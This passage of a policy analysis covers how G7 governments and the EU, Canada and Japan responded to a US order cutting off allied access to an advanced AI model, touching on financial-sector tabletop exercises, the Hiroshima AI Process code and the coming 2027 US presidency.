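A high-level group would help only if its members could speak for their governments and share sensitive information at short notice. 春夏冬 makes the same point about Japan, which would need to settle in advance how several ministries would choose and support its representative. A group that met twice a year to exchange prepared remarks would only add a fifth channel to the existing four.

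### Exercises for the financial system

The finance ministries have gone furthest towards practising for an emergency. On 16 October, a day after G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok, Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis, without using real computer systems, to work out who would call whom and what powers each has.

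Financial officials worry that AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and that many banks depend on the same few suppliers, so one break-in could affect them all. The Cyber Expert Group had completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across G7 countries on 18 May. The previous autumn, it had also published a general statement on AI that encouraged countries to monitor developments and work with companies and universities (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The G7 had not set a date for the new exercises. If they go ahead, they could reveal gaps that a declaration wouldn't, such as supervisors not knowing whom to contact at an AI company. However, they would cover only the financial system, and the organisers could easily leave out the case in which one member cuts off the others.

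### Four positions on access

The first American argument is that the US government would face much of the blame if a foreign army or spy service used American companies' models to attack other countries. Officials were worried about misuse by Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies. On the day the ban ended, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If officials hold that view, a sudden order makes sense, because a warning to allies could leak and give attackers time to use the model. During the summit, a White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", The Jerusalem Post reported.

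The administration does not want heavy regulation either. An executive order from early June created a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it. On paper, this is lighter than EU law. But the June episode showed that the administration could use export controls against a company without publishing a test for it to meet, and that power makes the scheme feel less voluntary.

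European leaders argued that access was in everyone's interest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that Europeans and Americans "use each other's trusted technology" and have interconnected financial systems, according to The National (2026). A European bank that can't defend itself is a danger to the American banks it trades with. Some European lawmakers were angrier and called the American power a "kill switch". The EU has a programme to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, and the Commission had presented plans to strengthen European technology that month. These will take years, so the EU needs American models in the meantime. It can now enforce its AI Act against their developers, but it could hardly punish a company for obeying an American order, and shutting a model out of Europe would worsen the shortage.

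In June, before the summit, Canada announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. On his way to the summit, Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and he told reporters that the Anthropic case showed a need to "build out and diversify". Yet Canada also said yes to the idea of an American-led coalition, according to the headline of Constantin's report. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since Canada borders the United States and has one sizeable model developer of its own, which gives it reason to keep both options open.

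Japan's public position was mostly about the Hiroshima AI Process. In October Fujii called it a common foundation for governing AI and said it should respond quickly to new risks. He offered to work with other G7 countries and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information. 春夏冬 thinks the result suited Japan well, because France built its statement on the Hiroshima AI Process and the Paris declaration. If the G7 had started a new institution, members would have had to compete over its design, whereas Japan already helps run the existing scheme. This is a fair reading of Japan's interest, but the process did not protect Japanese companies in June.

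### A code for companies in a club of unequal governments

The code applies to companies and does not cover what G7 governments owe one another. The United States could therefore cut off its partners overnight without breaching any G7 text on AI. Anthropic had reported under the code and tested its safeguards with governments, but this made no visible difference to what happened to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had just helped test the model's safeguards, but the order, read literally, barred the institute's British staff from the model.

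The order also stopped a release within hours, and within eighteen days it led the developer to promise to report malicious activity to a named government. The code has achieved nothing equivalent since 2023, and can't, because the G7, unlike the United States, has no legal power over the companies. But the United States acted as a single member, applied its own standards and received all the promises.

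This inequality predates the June order. The three developers whose heads attracted the most attention at Evian are all subject to American law, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. The Associated Press quoted Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as saying that Europe, Canada and others could be in an "extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access. Cohere, which had bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, came to the summit to sell partnerships that would let countries own their models, data and computing.

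The United States is constrained too, because its AI developers need foreign customers. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks before it had to switch off its best products. Customers who fear another ban may switch to open-weight models, which they could keep running whatever any government ordered. The strongest of these are Chinese, so a second order like the one in June could push allies towards the country that the United States wanted to keep out.

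Bitter thinks that the other members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time, and leaves open whether they can do both for long. They probably can in the short term, because building up Cohere or Mistral doesn't stop a government from sharing information about attacks. They would face a harder choice if Washington offered secure access to the models on condition that allies adopt its rules on who else may use them, or drop rules of their own. Small, dependent members would find it difficult to refuse.

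### The American presidency of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. In Paris, the ministers welcomed this and said they looked forward to further cooperation. Little is public about the presidency's plans for AI, and no agenda for the digital ministers seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The timing gives Washington more influence over the October proposals than any other member has. Unless France sets up the high-level group before the end of the year, the United States will decide whether to pursue the idea. It could use the group to agree on early warnings between allies, or build the American-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed. It could also drop the idea and deal with each government and company separately, as it did in June.
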